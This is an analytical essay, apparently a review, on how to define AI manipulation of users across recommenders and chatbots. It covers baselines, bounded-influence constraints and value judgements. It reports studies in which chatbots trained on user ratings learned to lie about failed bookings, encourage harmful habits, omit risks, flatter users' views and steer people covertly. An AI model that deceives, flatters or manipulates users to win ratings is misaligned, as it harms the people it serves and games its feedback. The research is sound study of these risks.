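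No objective is consistently worst. Real-time reward, which does badly with Bob, gives the right result for Derek because it counts his misery as a poet. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD succeed in all three cases by sticking to the default, which happens to be acceptable in each. They would do worse in a case like the pupil's, where the default is to learn nothing.

A counterexample shows that an objective can fail, but not how often it does. A system maximizing real-time reward converts Bob because he gets 100 points per step as a conspiracy theorist and only 10 otherwise. If conspiracy content were worth only 5 to him after conversion, converting him would not increase the total reward over any horizon. The researchers chose scores they thought a person might plausibly report, but they had no data on how often real people resemble Bob or Derek. They also judged for themselves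 which outcomes were acceptable, and they invite readers to disagree.

The model assumes that we know exactly what each self wants and how each action changes the person. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the selves still disagree even with that knowledge. That seems right, but the argument doesn't prove that every objective fails. They briefly tried formulas from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences, and found no clear improvement. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help friends whose preferences change, without a theory of whose preferences should count.

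In recent work, Kanwal and Tran question whether one cognitive state can represent a person even at a single moment. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and abstract values, which can conflict at the same time. When Alice asks for fast food, she may want to eat it and still want to be someone who refuses it. Real-time reward requires the system to serve the present Alice, but doesn't specify which of these wishes to serve. Kanwal and Tran also point out that asking about preferences can help create them. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Bob's scores may therefore depend partly on how someone asks him.

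*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, finds that recent work shares an intuition that alignment should respond to gradual changes in norms and expectations rather than rely on a snapshot of preferences, which would help avoid lock-in. But a system that simply follows Bob's changing preferences will keep showing him conspiracy content once he is converted, so it also needs a way to decide which changes to follow. The survey describes a 2024 framework by Klassen and co-authors that evaluates people's satisfaction over a whole course of events instead of after each output. For Bob, the designer would still have to choose whose satisfaction to count.

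## Do the definitions work for conversational assistants?

People who ask a chatbot a question usually want it to change their beliefs. If someone wrongly thinks that two medicines are safe to take together, a good chatbot will change her mind. The definitions built for recommenders treat a change in the user as a possible sign of manipulation, because nobody asked the feed to cause it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a person's cognitive state includes her beliefs, so correcting her mistake about the medicines counts as influence. The paper doesn't treat all influence as bad, and notes that influence may be the main reason to build an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

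Recommenders are also easier to describe mathematically. A recommender picks an item from a catalogue, the user clicks on it or doesn't, and a list of numbers can represent the user's interests. An assistant can write any text, and what matters about the user might be her belief about a drug, her trust in her doctor or her mood that evening. The assistant's objective is unclear too. Developers train the assistant in several stages, and a company that uses it can then add a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the user normally doesn't see. Training might not reward an assistant for making users anxious, but instructions to sell insurance could still give it a reason to do so.

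### Without the assistant

Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that her two medicines interact dangerously. After talking to an assistant, she puts it at 85%. She would have stayed at 20% on her own, reached 50% after using a search engine, or reached 80% after asking a pharmacist. The assistant's influence is therefore 65, 35 or 5 percentage points, depending on which of these is the baseline.

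Silence is the simplest baseline and the closest to an inaction policy, but comparing against it measures the whole effect of answering the question, including any help the answer gives. Using a search engine is probably closer to what many users would have done instead, although search engines also rank what users see. A pharmacist serves more as a standard for how much a good adviser would have changed this user's mind than as a prediction of what she would have done. The human tutor that Kanwal and Tran suggest for educational software is the same kind of baseline.

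None of these comparisons shows how the assistant got her to 85%. The numbers would be the same whether it cited a real clinical trial or invented one.

### A judge who has already read the answer

Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same question, a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* likens this to final reward, which evaluates everything by the person's state at the end. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so any effect it had on their beliefs or mood influences their rating. An answer can therefore score higher by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or omitting inconvenient facts.

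For example, a rater might give 6 points out of 10 to a correct but cautious answer, and 8 to a wrong answer because its confident tone convinces her. If she knew the facts, she would give the wrong answer a 2. A reward model trained on such ratings learns to score the wrong answer higher. Freezing the reward model before training the assistant doesn't help, because the confident tone has already influenced the ratings used to train the reward model.

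Scoring an answer by what the rater would have thought of it beforehand isn't much better. A user who believes that antibiotics cure colds would mark down a correct answer before reading the explanation. People ask questions because they expect to be better judges afterwards. Final reward, which uses the rater's later judgment, accounts for that, but it gives the same credit to an answer that made her a worse judge.

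RLHF for language models only loosely resembles final reward, and the same paper also lists it under myopic reward. Both descriptions can fit, because the rater looks back over a finished answer, as in final reward, but training on single answers ignores the rest of the conversation, as in myopic reward. The rater is also often not the user. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general. If the ratings come from users, it can learn which tactics work on which people.

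### Training on simulated users

The 2024 experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot learned to encourage drug use in the few users who rewarded it, also covered three other tasks. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The same model also played the users, except in the advice task, where GPT-4o-mini supplied their ratings. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated about 128,000 opening situations. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the chatbot to write more like the best-rated ones and less like the worst-rated ones. Conversations were only one or two turns long.

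| Task | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit they wanted to indulge | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The rest of the conversation, if they had tried something harmful and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
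| Politics | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The definitions from earlier sections treat these tasks differently. In the therapy and politics tasks, the user already wants encouragement or agreement, and the conversation ends after one reply, so the chatbot gains by pleasing her without changing her. A penalty on preference shifts would barely apply, and an objective that held her preferences fixed would still reward telling her to drink. A definition based on changed preferences can therefore miss the therapy chatbot, whose behaviour is perhaps the most alarming of the four. In the booking and advice tasks, the rating depends on a change in the user, either her false belief that she has a ticket or her decision to try smoking, so the chatbot does have a control incentive. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour *feedback gaming* rather than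 tampering because they think it is more natural to see the chatbot as exploiting flaws in how users rate it than as changing their values.

At first, every simulated user was susceptible. When the researchers cut the susceptible share of therapy users to as little as 2%, the chatbot's targeting of them showed little sign of weakening. The result also held when the researchers removed statements or hints that these users were gullible from their descriptions.

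Two attempts to prevent this had limited success. One mixed standard safety data into every round of training, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the safety data made up to 75% of the total. It did improve the chatbot's scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The other was to have a second language model screen the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried four versions, which differed in how they asked the second model for its judgement and in whether they discarded the harmful replies or used them as bad examples. Screening often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and politics tasks, it removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that passed.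 In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. A user would eventually have noticed a missing ticket, but she might never find out that the chatbot had talked her out of a trip because its booking tool was broken.

Williams and colleagues also had one of the therapy chatbots write out its reasoning before it replied. This reasoning nearly always described the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often included a plan to manipulate her for her own benefit. This looks like evidence of intent, but written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrived at its answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion from it.

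They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one about three times the size of the original chatbot. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, which should in theory produce more manipulation, but training became too unstable to test this. They concede that the advice task is unrealistic. They ran no experiments on real users, partly for ethical reasons, and point instead to a study with human participants by Wen and co-authors from the same year. It found that RLHF could teach models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

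### Defining manipulation by its methods

Another approach defines manipulation by how the assistant tries to influence the user, not by the result. Akbulut and colleagues take their definition from a 2024 framework by El-Sayed and colleagues. Unlike rational persuasion, manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. On this view, manipulation always does *process harm*, even if the user doesn't change her mind, because it fails to respect her ability to decide for herself. It does *outcome harm* only if it succeeds and the change is bad for her.

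This definition suits assistants because they can change a user's beliefs without counting as manipulative, and because it needs no baseline to classify a message. The word "deliberately" brings back the problem of intent, but the researchers avoid it in practice by looking for eight observable cues in the text: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the user's sources of information, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

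Their 2026 evaluation tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. It tested what a finished model does when instructed to pursue a covert goal, whereas Williams's experiment tested what a model learns from ratings. Participants considered a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. They gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more.

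As a control, about a third of participants read slanted information cards. The others talked for at least five exchanges with a model that had a covert goal. For half of these participants, the model was instructed to use manipulative cues (*explicit steering*). For the rest, it had no instruction to manipulate and was told not to deceive or make up information (*non-explicit steering*).

A second language model searched for cues only in the replies from the policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% of those without it. The next table covers participants who had leaned against the side that the cards or the model favoured, and shows how often they crossed the midpoint of the scale to that side. The percentages come from the study's published counts and odds ratios.

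| Subject | Slanted cards | Model, non-explicit steering | Model, explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues, while the share of people who changed sides rose by about three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The model influenced people more than the cards did, but most of that advantage was present without the extra cues. In finance, the researchers suggest that talking to the model may have helped participants engage with technical details. If so, part of the model's large effect there was rational persuasion rather than the manipulation the study was testing for.

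In health, by contrast, the model outperformed the cards only when told to manipulate, and the difference between the two kinds of steering was statistically significant. The study didn't count cues in the health conversations, so it can't show whether they caused this difference.

The effects on behaviour were smaller. On public policy, 34% of people who read the cards agreed to sign a petition for the favoured side, compared with 39% and 40% in the two groups that talked to the model. In finance, 52% of people who read the cards staked some of a bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 60% and 62% in the groups that talked to the model. In health, the model had no detectable effect on behaviour.

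Conversations in which the model appealed to guilt or fear were less likely to change people's minds, while those in which it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the user's sources were more likely to. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. Guilt may put people off, or the model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

The choice of baseline also affects these results. The researchers presented the policy cards as summaries of search results, the finance cards as analysts' views and the health cards as reviews from a focus group. The health cards were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model did poorly against them. If they had worked only as well as the policy cards, the model's 41% would have looked like a success. Participants in India also changed their beliefs and acted at different rates from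 those in the other two countries. But these comparisons pool the card readers with everyone who used the model, so they don't show that the model's effect varied by country.

A cleaner baseline would be the same model with no side to promote. Akbulut and colleagues tried this only with simulated participants, telling the model to help them reach a decision, and found cues in 1.9% of its replies. Using this baseline with real people would isolate the effect of the covert goal, but it would count the ordinary assistant's influence as part of the baseline. The steered models also used cues more than twice as often with simulated participants as with real ones, which is a reason for caution about experiments like Williams's.

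### How well can anyone recognise a cue?

The definition depends on telling a fair argument from an unfair one. An appeal to fear, for example, counts as manipulative if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so whoever judges it has to know how great the danger is. The language model that looked for cues was right about 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts, but on a harder set of mostly borderline cases, it agreed with ordinary people only 57% of the time.

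Experts then labelled a small part of the harder set. Their agreement with the language model scored 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with lay raters was slightly worse than chance. Akbulut and colleagues correctly conclude that the model is closer to the experts than lay raters are, but 0.15 is still very low. Errors of this kind probably don't explain the large difference between 30.3% and 8.8%, since the same model produced both figures, but neither figure is precise.

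The list of cues also doesn't cover flattery or omission. In the advice task, Williams's chatbot led users towards harmful choices by leaving things out. A longer list could cover these, but training can lead a model to tactics that nobody has listed, as when the booking chatbot started asking about the weather.

### Limiting how far the user moves

Kanwal and Tran return to comparing the person with a baseline, but they set a limit on influence instead of trying to define which influence is bad. Let π be the assistant's policy, π₀ the baseline policy and θₜ the user's preferences at time *t*. The divergence at time *t* is

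Δ(*t*) = *d*(expected θₜ under π, expected θₜ under π₀),

where *d* is a measure of distance. The *bounded-influence constraint* allows a policy only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step.

*B* limits the total distance from the baseline over the whole period, and δ limits the distance at each step. Suppose *B* is 3, δ is 0.3 and each step is a day. An assistant persuades a user to care more about exercise, which permanently moves her 0.2 away from the baseline. That is within the daily limit, but it adds 0.2 to the total every day. On the sixteenth day the total reaches 3.2, and the policy breaks the constraint even though nothing has changed since the first day. The cumulative limit restricts how long a change lasts as well as how large it is, which is awkward for an assistant that teaches people things they are meant to remember.

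In Kanwal and Tran's formula, δ limits how far the user is from the baseline at any moment, although they describe it as a limit on the speed of change. With δ = 0.3, the formula on its own allows a jump of 0.3 in a single day but forbids a drift of 0.01 a day from the thirty-first day onwards. A limit on speed would have to cap how much the divergence grows from one step to the next.

Depending on the choice of π₀, the constraint can also cover cases that other definitions miss. Williams's therapy chatbot leaves a user as keen on drinking as she was before. The chatbot's divergence may be small if the baseline is silence, but it is large if the baseline is a competent therapist who would have made her less keen.

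This model separates beliefs from preferences, unlike the model with a single cognitive state. Another constraint, *epistemic integrity*, forbids increasing the expected error in any belief that shapes the user's preferences. An assistant may therefore correct a user's beliefs about her medicines, but it may not scare her off a flight by listing real crashes if that makes her estimate of the risk less accurate. Checking only whether each statement is true would miss this. The constraint covers only factual errors, and it needs a reliable standard of evidence to measure them against. It also doesn't exempt true information from the limits on preference change. If a user stops wanting a supplement after learning that it is harmful, the change counts against the budget unless the baseline policy would also have told her.

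Kanwal and Tran don't report testing the constraint, and they leave the baseline, the distance measure and both limits for others to choose. Where preferences can't be observed, they suggest comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation. An experiment like Google DeepMind's could collect such choices, but participants in that experiment had one conversation each, and the constraint is meant for systems that people use for months.

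### What each definition needs to know

| Definition | What one must know to apply it | Main difficulty with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-shift penalty | The user's preferences with and without the system, and how they lead to choices | Conversations rarely consist of choices from a known list |
| Control incentive | The causal graph and the system's objective | Nobody has an agreed list of the variables in a user's mind, and the system prompt can change the objective |
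| Intent | What the assistant would do if the outcome were guaranteed | Stating the guarantee in the prompt can change the request |
| Process-based definition | Which methods are illegitimate, and the facts needed to recognise them | Judges disagree about borderline cases |
| Bounded influence | The baseline policy, expected preferences under both policies, a distance measure and two limits | Preferences are hidden, and nobody has set the limits |

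The process-based definition needs the least information about the user, since a judge can often apply it to a transcript alone. This makes it the most practical of the five for testing an assistant before release. But the result depends on which transcripts the judge sees. A chatbot that manipulates one user in fifty will look harmless in most transcripts, and Williams and colleagues note that ordinary tests may never include the kind of user who triggers the behaviour. They recommend checking the model's replies to the kinds of conversation it was trained on, which only the developer can do.

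## Do the baselines contain value judgements?

Most of the definitions so far require a designer to make choices before anything can be calculated. The bounded-influence constraint, for example, needs a baseline policy, a measure of distance and two limits. Some of the questions involved are factual, such as how people's interests would develop with a different feed. But facts alone can't settle which feed to compare with, or how much change is too much. Kanwal and Tran accept this, and write that each such choice reflects "normative commitments" as well as empirical assumptions.

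In 2023, Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that in the approaches based on natural preference shifts and delicate states, one of which was Carroll's own from the year before, "the value-ladenness is hidden behind some of the design choices". They asked what a designer should do if users would become more left-wing, more right-wing or more polarised without the system.

The 2023 survey quotes a definition by Richens and co-authors, under which an action harms a person if she would have been "on balance better off" without it. The natural-shift penalty also compares two courses of events, but by the distance between them rather than by which is better for her. That distance is evidence of harm only if the baseline was acceptable, which is a value judgement, even though calculating the distance requires no view about what is good for people.

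A definition *contains* a value judgement if two people could agree on all the facts and still reasonably disagree about its verdict. Saying that it *hides* the judgement is a stronger charge, because it means that readers are likely to mistake the verdict for a plain fact. Neither makes the definition *arbitrary*, which would mean that there was no good reason to prefer one choice to another. For example, a low speed limit outside a school contains a judgement about risk and convenience, but everyone knows that the limit was chosen, and there are good reasons for keeping it low.

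### One penalty, several baselines

In the toy example, showing G leaves every user's interests broad and earns 1.2 expected clicks, while showing N leaves every user absorbed and earns 1.4. Now suppose that a share *q* of users would have become absorbed without the recommender. As an illustration, which is simpler than the penalty Carroll and colleagues used in 2022, subtract 0.3 times the gap between *q* and the share who are absorbed with the recommender. The scores are

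G: 1.2 − 0.3*q*

N: 1.4 − 0.3(1 − *q*).

The value of *q* depends on what replaces the recommender. The values in this table are invented.

| Replacement | *q* | Score for G | Score for N | Better item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No platform | 0 | 1.20 | 1.10 | G |
| Random feed | 0.1 | 1.17 | 1.13 | G |
| A competitor's feed | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.25 | N |

The switch comes at *q* = 1/6. The recommender, its users and the penalty are the same in every row. A field experiment might estimate *q* for each replacement, but the designer couldn't learn from it which replacement to use.

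The table assumes that every user sees the same first item. If the recommender can show N to some users and G to others, it does best by absorbing exactly the share *q*, because absorbing more users gets more clicks and narrows the gap until that point, after which the penalty grows faster than the clicks. So the penalised recommender will reproduce whatever amount of absorption the designer treats as natural, though not necessarily in the same users.

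The designer also has to decide when the comparison starts. Suppose nobody in a town became absorbed in a single topic before the platform arrived. Ten years later, half of the town's teenagers would become absorbed in one even if they never opened the app, because their friends use it and the local media have copied its style. If the comparison starts before the platform existed, *q* is 0 and the penalty favours G. If it starts today, *q* is 0.5 and the penalty favours N, because the platform's past influence now counts as part of the natural course.

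The weight on the penalty matters too. If it is *w* instead of 0.3, G wins only when *w*(1 − 2*q*) is more than 0.2. With a weight of 1, G wins only when *q* is below 0.4. If half or more of the users would have become absorbed anyway, N wins at any weight.

Leaving the penalty out is still a choice of weight, because it is the same as setting the weight to zero. Carroll and colleagues made this point in 2022 when they argued that preference shifts should be given some positive or negative value, rather than the zero value they have in current systems.

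The penalty could count only absorption above the baseline, so that G would not lose points for keeping people's interests broad. The switch would then move from 1/6 to 1/3. But the designer would have to say that being absorbed is worse than having broad interests, and the point of using natural shifts was to avoid saying which preferences are worse.

Finally, the designer decides *which parts of a person to protect*. The penalty in the example measures only how broad someone's interests are. An item that turned left-wing users into right-wing ones would incur no penalty if their interests stayed equally broad. A designer who adds political views to the measure must also decide how large a political change is equivalent to losing an interest in music. Straight-line distance gives an answer, but only because someone has already put politics and music on numerical scales.

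It isn't clear what counts as a change in preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of someone who doesn't want breakfast because she has just eaten it. Her preference may have changed, or she may just be full. The paper defines a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer about her evaluations at that moment. Such methods also pick up moods, false beliefs and mistakes, so they might infer that a bad chess player is trying to lose.

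Someone therefore has to decide which patterns are preferences and which are errors. According to the 2024 paper, earlier work has shown that it is impossible in general to learn people's biases from their behaviour. A designer who hopes to avoid this decision by discovering a user's true preferences would still need assumptions about how the user errs.

### Why defer to what would have happened anyway?

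The third row of the table is the most troubling, because the recommender incurs no penalty for absorbing half its users when a competitor would have done so. Advertising could have the same effect. If a campaign would have made half of all teenagers want to smoke, a recommender that made a different half want to smoke would show no gap.

Kanwal and Tran give several reasons not to take people's existing preferences at face value. Feminist scholars and scholars of race have argued that unequal power influences what people want from work, how willing they are to obey and how readily they speak up for themselves. Public health campaigns treat the desire to smoke as a legitimate target, partly because misinformation and addiction help create it. Schools try to develop fairness and tolerance in children who might not otherwise acquire them. In such cases, people are trying to change how preferences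 would naturally develop.

One argument for deferring to it anyway is that nobody designed it. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) defends a similar distinction, between what someone designed and what nobody did, against Cass Sunstein. An employer has to decide what happens to staff who never fill in a pension form. Enrolling them and leaving them out are both defaults, and forcing everyone to answer keeps them from doing something else. Sunstein concludes that "choice architecture", the setting in which people choose, is inevitable. He counts even a sunny day or a steep hill as part of it.

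Koralus replies that this stretches the term too far. Many old cities grew gradually as people responded to local constraints, and calling the result urban planning doesn't show that planning is inevitable. He also argues that a government has to distinguish between what it does and what it allows, because a liberal government must allow many things that it may not do itself. Perhaps a company whose feed reaches millions of people should similarly let them develop interests that it would have no right to give them.

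This argument supports some baselines better than others. A random feed has no aim, and life without the platform contains many influences that pull in different directions. But a competitor's feed or an advertising campaign is as deliberate as the system under test. Comparing the system with these could miss a problem they all share, just as comparing one factory with others that pollute the same river would find nothing wrong. These are reasons to choose the first or second row of the table over the third, so the choice isn't arbitrary.

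But these reasons for limiting what the company may do to people don't show that people will be better off if it does nothing, since a steep hill can still injure someone. We also can't use the argument to assign a numerical value to *q* in a society where nearly everyone's surroundings already include recommenders.

### Calling the same item a mathematics lesson

The tutoring program had the same numbers as the toy recommender. To test the penalty in the same way, let N be a first mathematics lesson that leaves people fascinated by the subject, and let *q* be the share who would have come to love it anyway.

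At *q* = 0, the penalty still favours G, so people who would never discover mathematics on their own, and who arguably need the lesson most, don't get it. At *q* = 0.5, the penalty favours N and everyone gets the lesson. If absorption is bad and a love of mathematics is good, the penalty gives the right result in one story exactly when it gives the wrong result in the other. No value of *q* or of the weight gives the right result in both, because the two stories have the same numbers.

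The 2024 paper makes this argument using the examples of Bob, the man whom conspiracy content would convert, and Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can leave Diana alone or nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once exercise has energised her, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for times when she is tired. If the trainer then leaves her alone, she becomes tired again.

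Natural Bob and converted Bob have the same scores, and the system's actions change Bob and Diana in the same way. Yet many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. An objective that depends only on these numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike. Natural-shifts reward leaves both alone, while final reward nudges Diana and converts Bob. The paper concludes that even if there is one correct way to treat each person, the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify it.

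The obvious reply is that the model leaves out how accurate Bob's and Diana's beliefs are. Including this would distinguish the two cases, because converting Bob gives him false beliefs and exercising doesn't do that to Diana. The paper accepts that one can write a suitable objective for cases this simple, but it is concerned with systems such as social media feeds, which influence people's hobbies, holidays and politics at once. For such systems, nobody can list in advance every fact that might make one kind of influence worse than another.

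I think the reply and the argument are both right, within limits. A richer model can separate Bob from Diana, but someone has to decide that accuracy matters and that, for example, the day of the week doesn't. That decision is easy to defend, but it can't be derived from the original numbers.

The example also relies on a judgement about Diana that not everyone will share. The paper raises the question of whether nudging her would be paternalistic. Someone who would leave both her and Bob alone would not object to natural-shifts reward here, though they may still object to it in the case of the mathematics lesson.

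### Three defences of the formal methods

Carroll and colleagues claimed only that "things shouldn't go too bad" if a system stays close to natural shifts, not that those shifts were good. A recommender that departs from them deserves a closer look.

This is a reasonable defence of an alarm. At *q* = 0.5, showing everyone G and showing everyone N both leave a gap of 0.5, so they would set off the alarm equally, and a person would have to decide which departure was worse. The defence is less convincing for a training penalty, because no person looks at the case. The two penalties are equal, so training favours N because it gets more clicks.

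Treating departures from a baseline as suspect also assumes that a harmful change is worse than a missed improvement. This assumption may be sensible for a system that influences millions of people in ways nobody fully understands, but it is much less sensible for a school. Kanwal and Tran argue that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows.

Path-specific objectives don't reward the system for changing someone's preferences, so the designer doesn't have to rank those preferences. In the toy example, G beat N by 0.1 under every baseline, so the choice of baseline didn't affect which scored higher, as it did under the penalty.

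The designer must still choose which states are delicate. Protecting all of a user's interests would also remove the reason to give her the mathematics lesson, so the designer must protect some interests and leave others open to influence. Carroll and colleagues ask how to draw that line. The definition of a delicate state doesn't avoid this judgement, because it refers to states that are easy to harm, and "harm" is already a value term. The method therefore removes the need to judge where people's preferences should end up, but someone must still judge which of those preferences a system may use for its own ends.

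The third defence is that a formal method at least makes its assumptions explicit, so people can dispute them. Kanwal and Tran consider this a central purpose of their framework. Anyone who thinks the designer has chosen the wrong *q* can put in another value and find that the verdict changes at 1/6, which they couldn't do with an unwritten policy of "not manipulating users".

Whether it works in practice depends on who sees the formula and how well they understand it. The 2022 paper calls the weights on its baselines *hyperparameters*, the usual term for settings that researchers choose before training. An engineer could easily read the equal weights in its experiments as a technical default, although they imply a position on how much a user's past self should count. Companies rarely publish such settings. Carroll and colleagues note that Twitter released parts of its algorithm without the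 model weights that auditors would most need. They recommend audits and more democratic control of these systems alongside better definitions.

### Asking the user

Perhaps the user should decide instead of the designer. A *meta-preference* is a preference about which preferences to have, or about how they may change. Ashton and Franklin argued in 2022 that any solution to preference manipulation in recommender systems requires knowing users' meta-preferences.

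Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. Meta could also ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone can consent to influence, for instance by asking a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics.

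This can distinguish between the two stories, which the penalty couldn't do, because the answer no longer depends on the baseline. If a user says she wants to keep her interests broad, the recommender should show her G, even if half of all users would have become absorbed without it. If she says she wants to enjoy mathematics, the program should give her the lesson, even if nobody would have come to enjoy it otherwise.

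Some judgements remain. A user could ask a recommender to make him hate a minority, and Carroll and colleagues accept that it may be wrong to respect some meta-preferences. Platforms also have a conflict of interest, since many users might ask to spend less time on them. And people change their minds about how they want to change, as Alice did about fast food. If her assistant's influence changed her mind, her later instruction is suspect, but finding that out requires comparing it with what she would have said without that influence.

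Most of the formal models also leave out meta-preferences. The 2024 paper acknowledges that its reward functions score what happens at each step and can't directly score a change from one reward function to another. It suggests adding a way to do this so that the model can represent personal autonomy better.

Kanwal and Tran use "meta-preferences" differently, to mean limits that the designer imposes on the system regardless of what any particular user has asked for. Besides bounded influence and epistemic integrity, these include *inner coherence*, which limits conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper commitments, and *reflective endorsement*, which limits how dissatisfied she is when she looks back at the end.

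Converted Bob may well satisfy both constraints, even though they sound harmless. He approves of his conversion, and a fanatic's wants and values can fit together better than those of someone with many interests. Kanwal and Tran say that their list is only one possible set of constraints. The constraints would rule out more together than each does alone, since turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist presumably makes his beliefs less accurate.

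### Looking at how the change came about

A user's approval doesn't settle the matter if the system produced that approval. Some philosophers instead judge a preference by how it developed. John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted it if she had paid attention. Her reflection must also be reasonably rational and free from influences that prevent her from thinking clearly about herself.

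Alfred Mele argues that autonomy depends on how a person acquired her values. He imagines two philosophers, one who became devoted to her work over many years and another who acquired exactly the same values overnight through brainwashing. Mele argues that only the first is autonomous in wanting what she wants. A test that examines only their present preferences must treat them alike.

Nora Ammann raises a similar question about AI, which she calls the problem of legitimate value change. If people's values are malleable and legitimately change over time, we need a way to tell those changes from illegitimate ones. Roughly, she argues that a change's legitimacy depends on how far the person can direct it themselves.

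This approach has an advantage over a baseline because we can use it to criticise the baseline too. Suppose an advertising campaign would have made someone want to smoke, using methods she would have rejected had she understood them. That desire fails Christman's test, and a recommender that produced it first is not excused by the fact that the campaign would have produced it anyway. Historical accounts can also treat item N differently in the two stories without ranking the results. A lesson that lets a student see why a proof works encourages her to think about what is happening to her, while a feed that holds her attention by always starting the next video may not.

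The value judgement is now about how her preferences formed. Someone must decide how much she would need to know about the recommender before her lack of resistance counted, and which influences prevent clear thinking, including whether tiredness is one. Children's early values also form before they can reflect on them, yet few people would call all of those values illegitimate. These questions may be easier to agree on than whether it is better to care about politics or music, but they are harder to put into a training objective, because a platform records what a user clicked and not what she would have thought about it if she had understood why it appeared. Christman's test is also a counterfactual, so someone must specify what would have happened otherwise, in this case for a better-informed version of the user.

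### Reporting several baselines

A developer could also publish results for several baselines instead of choosing one. For the toy recommender, the developer would report that G does better if fewer than one in six users would have become absorbed anyway, and that N does better otherwise. Readers could then see that the dispute is about *q*, and those who agreed on what should replace the recommender would know what to measure.

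The baselines sometimes agree. In the 2022 simulation, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender did worse than the unpenalised myopic one, whether judged by initial or natural preferences. Someone who accepts only one of these baselines can still conclude that the long-horizon recommender was worse, but someone who accepts neither has no reason to. Koralus makes a similar point about framing. He argues that for many choices, a large class of equivalent wordings gives roughly the same results, so it doesn't much matter which wording people see.

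When the baselines disagree, nothing in the report determines which to follow. A company could also choose a list of baselines that suits it, such as the feeds of its five most aggressive competitors. To prevent this, a regulator could require every company's list to include a random feed, a chronological feed and no platform at all. The regulator would then be making the value judgement, but in public and before it knew which baselines made a particular company look good.
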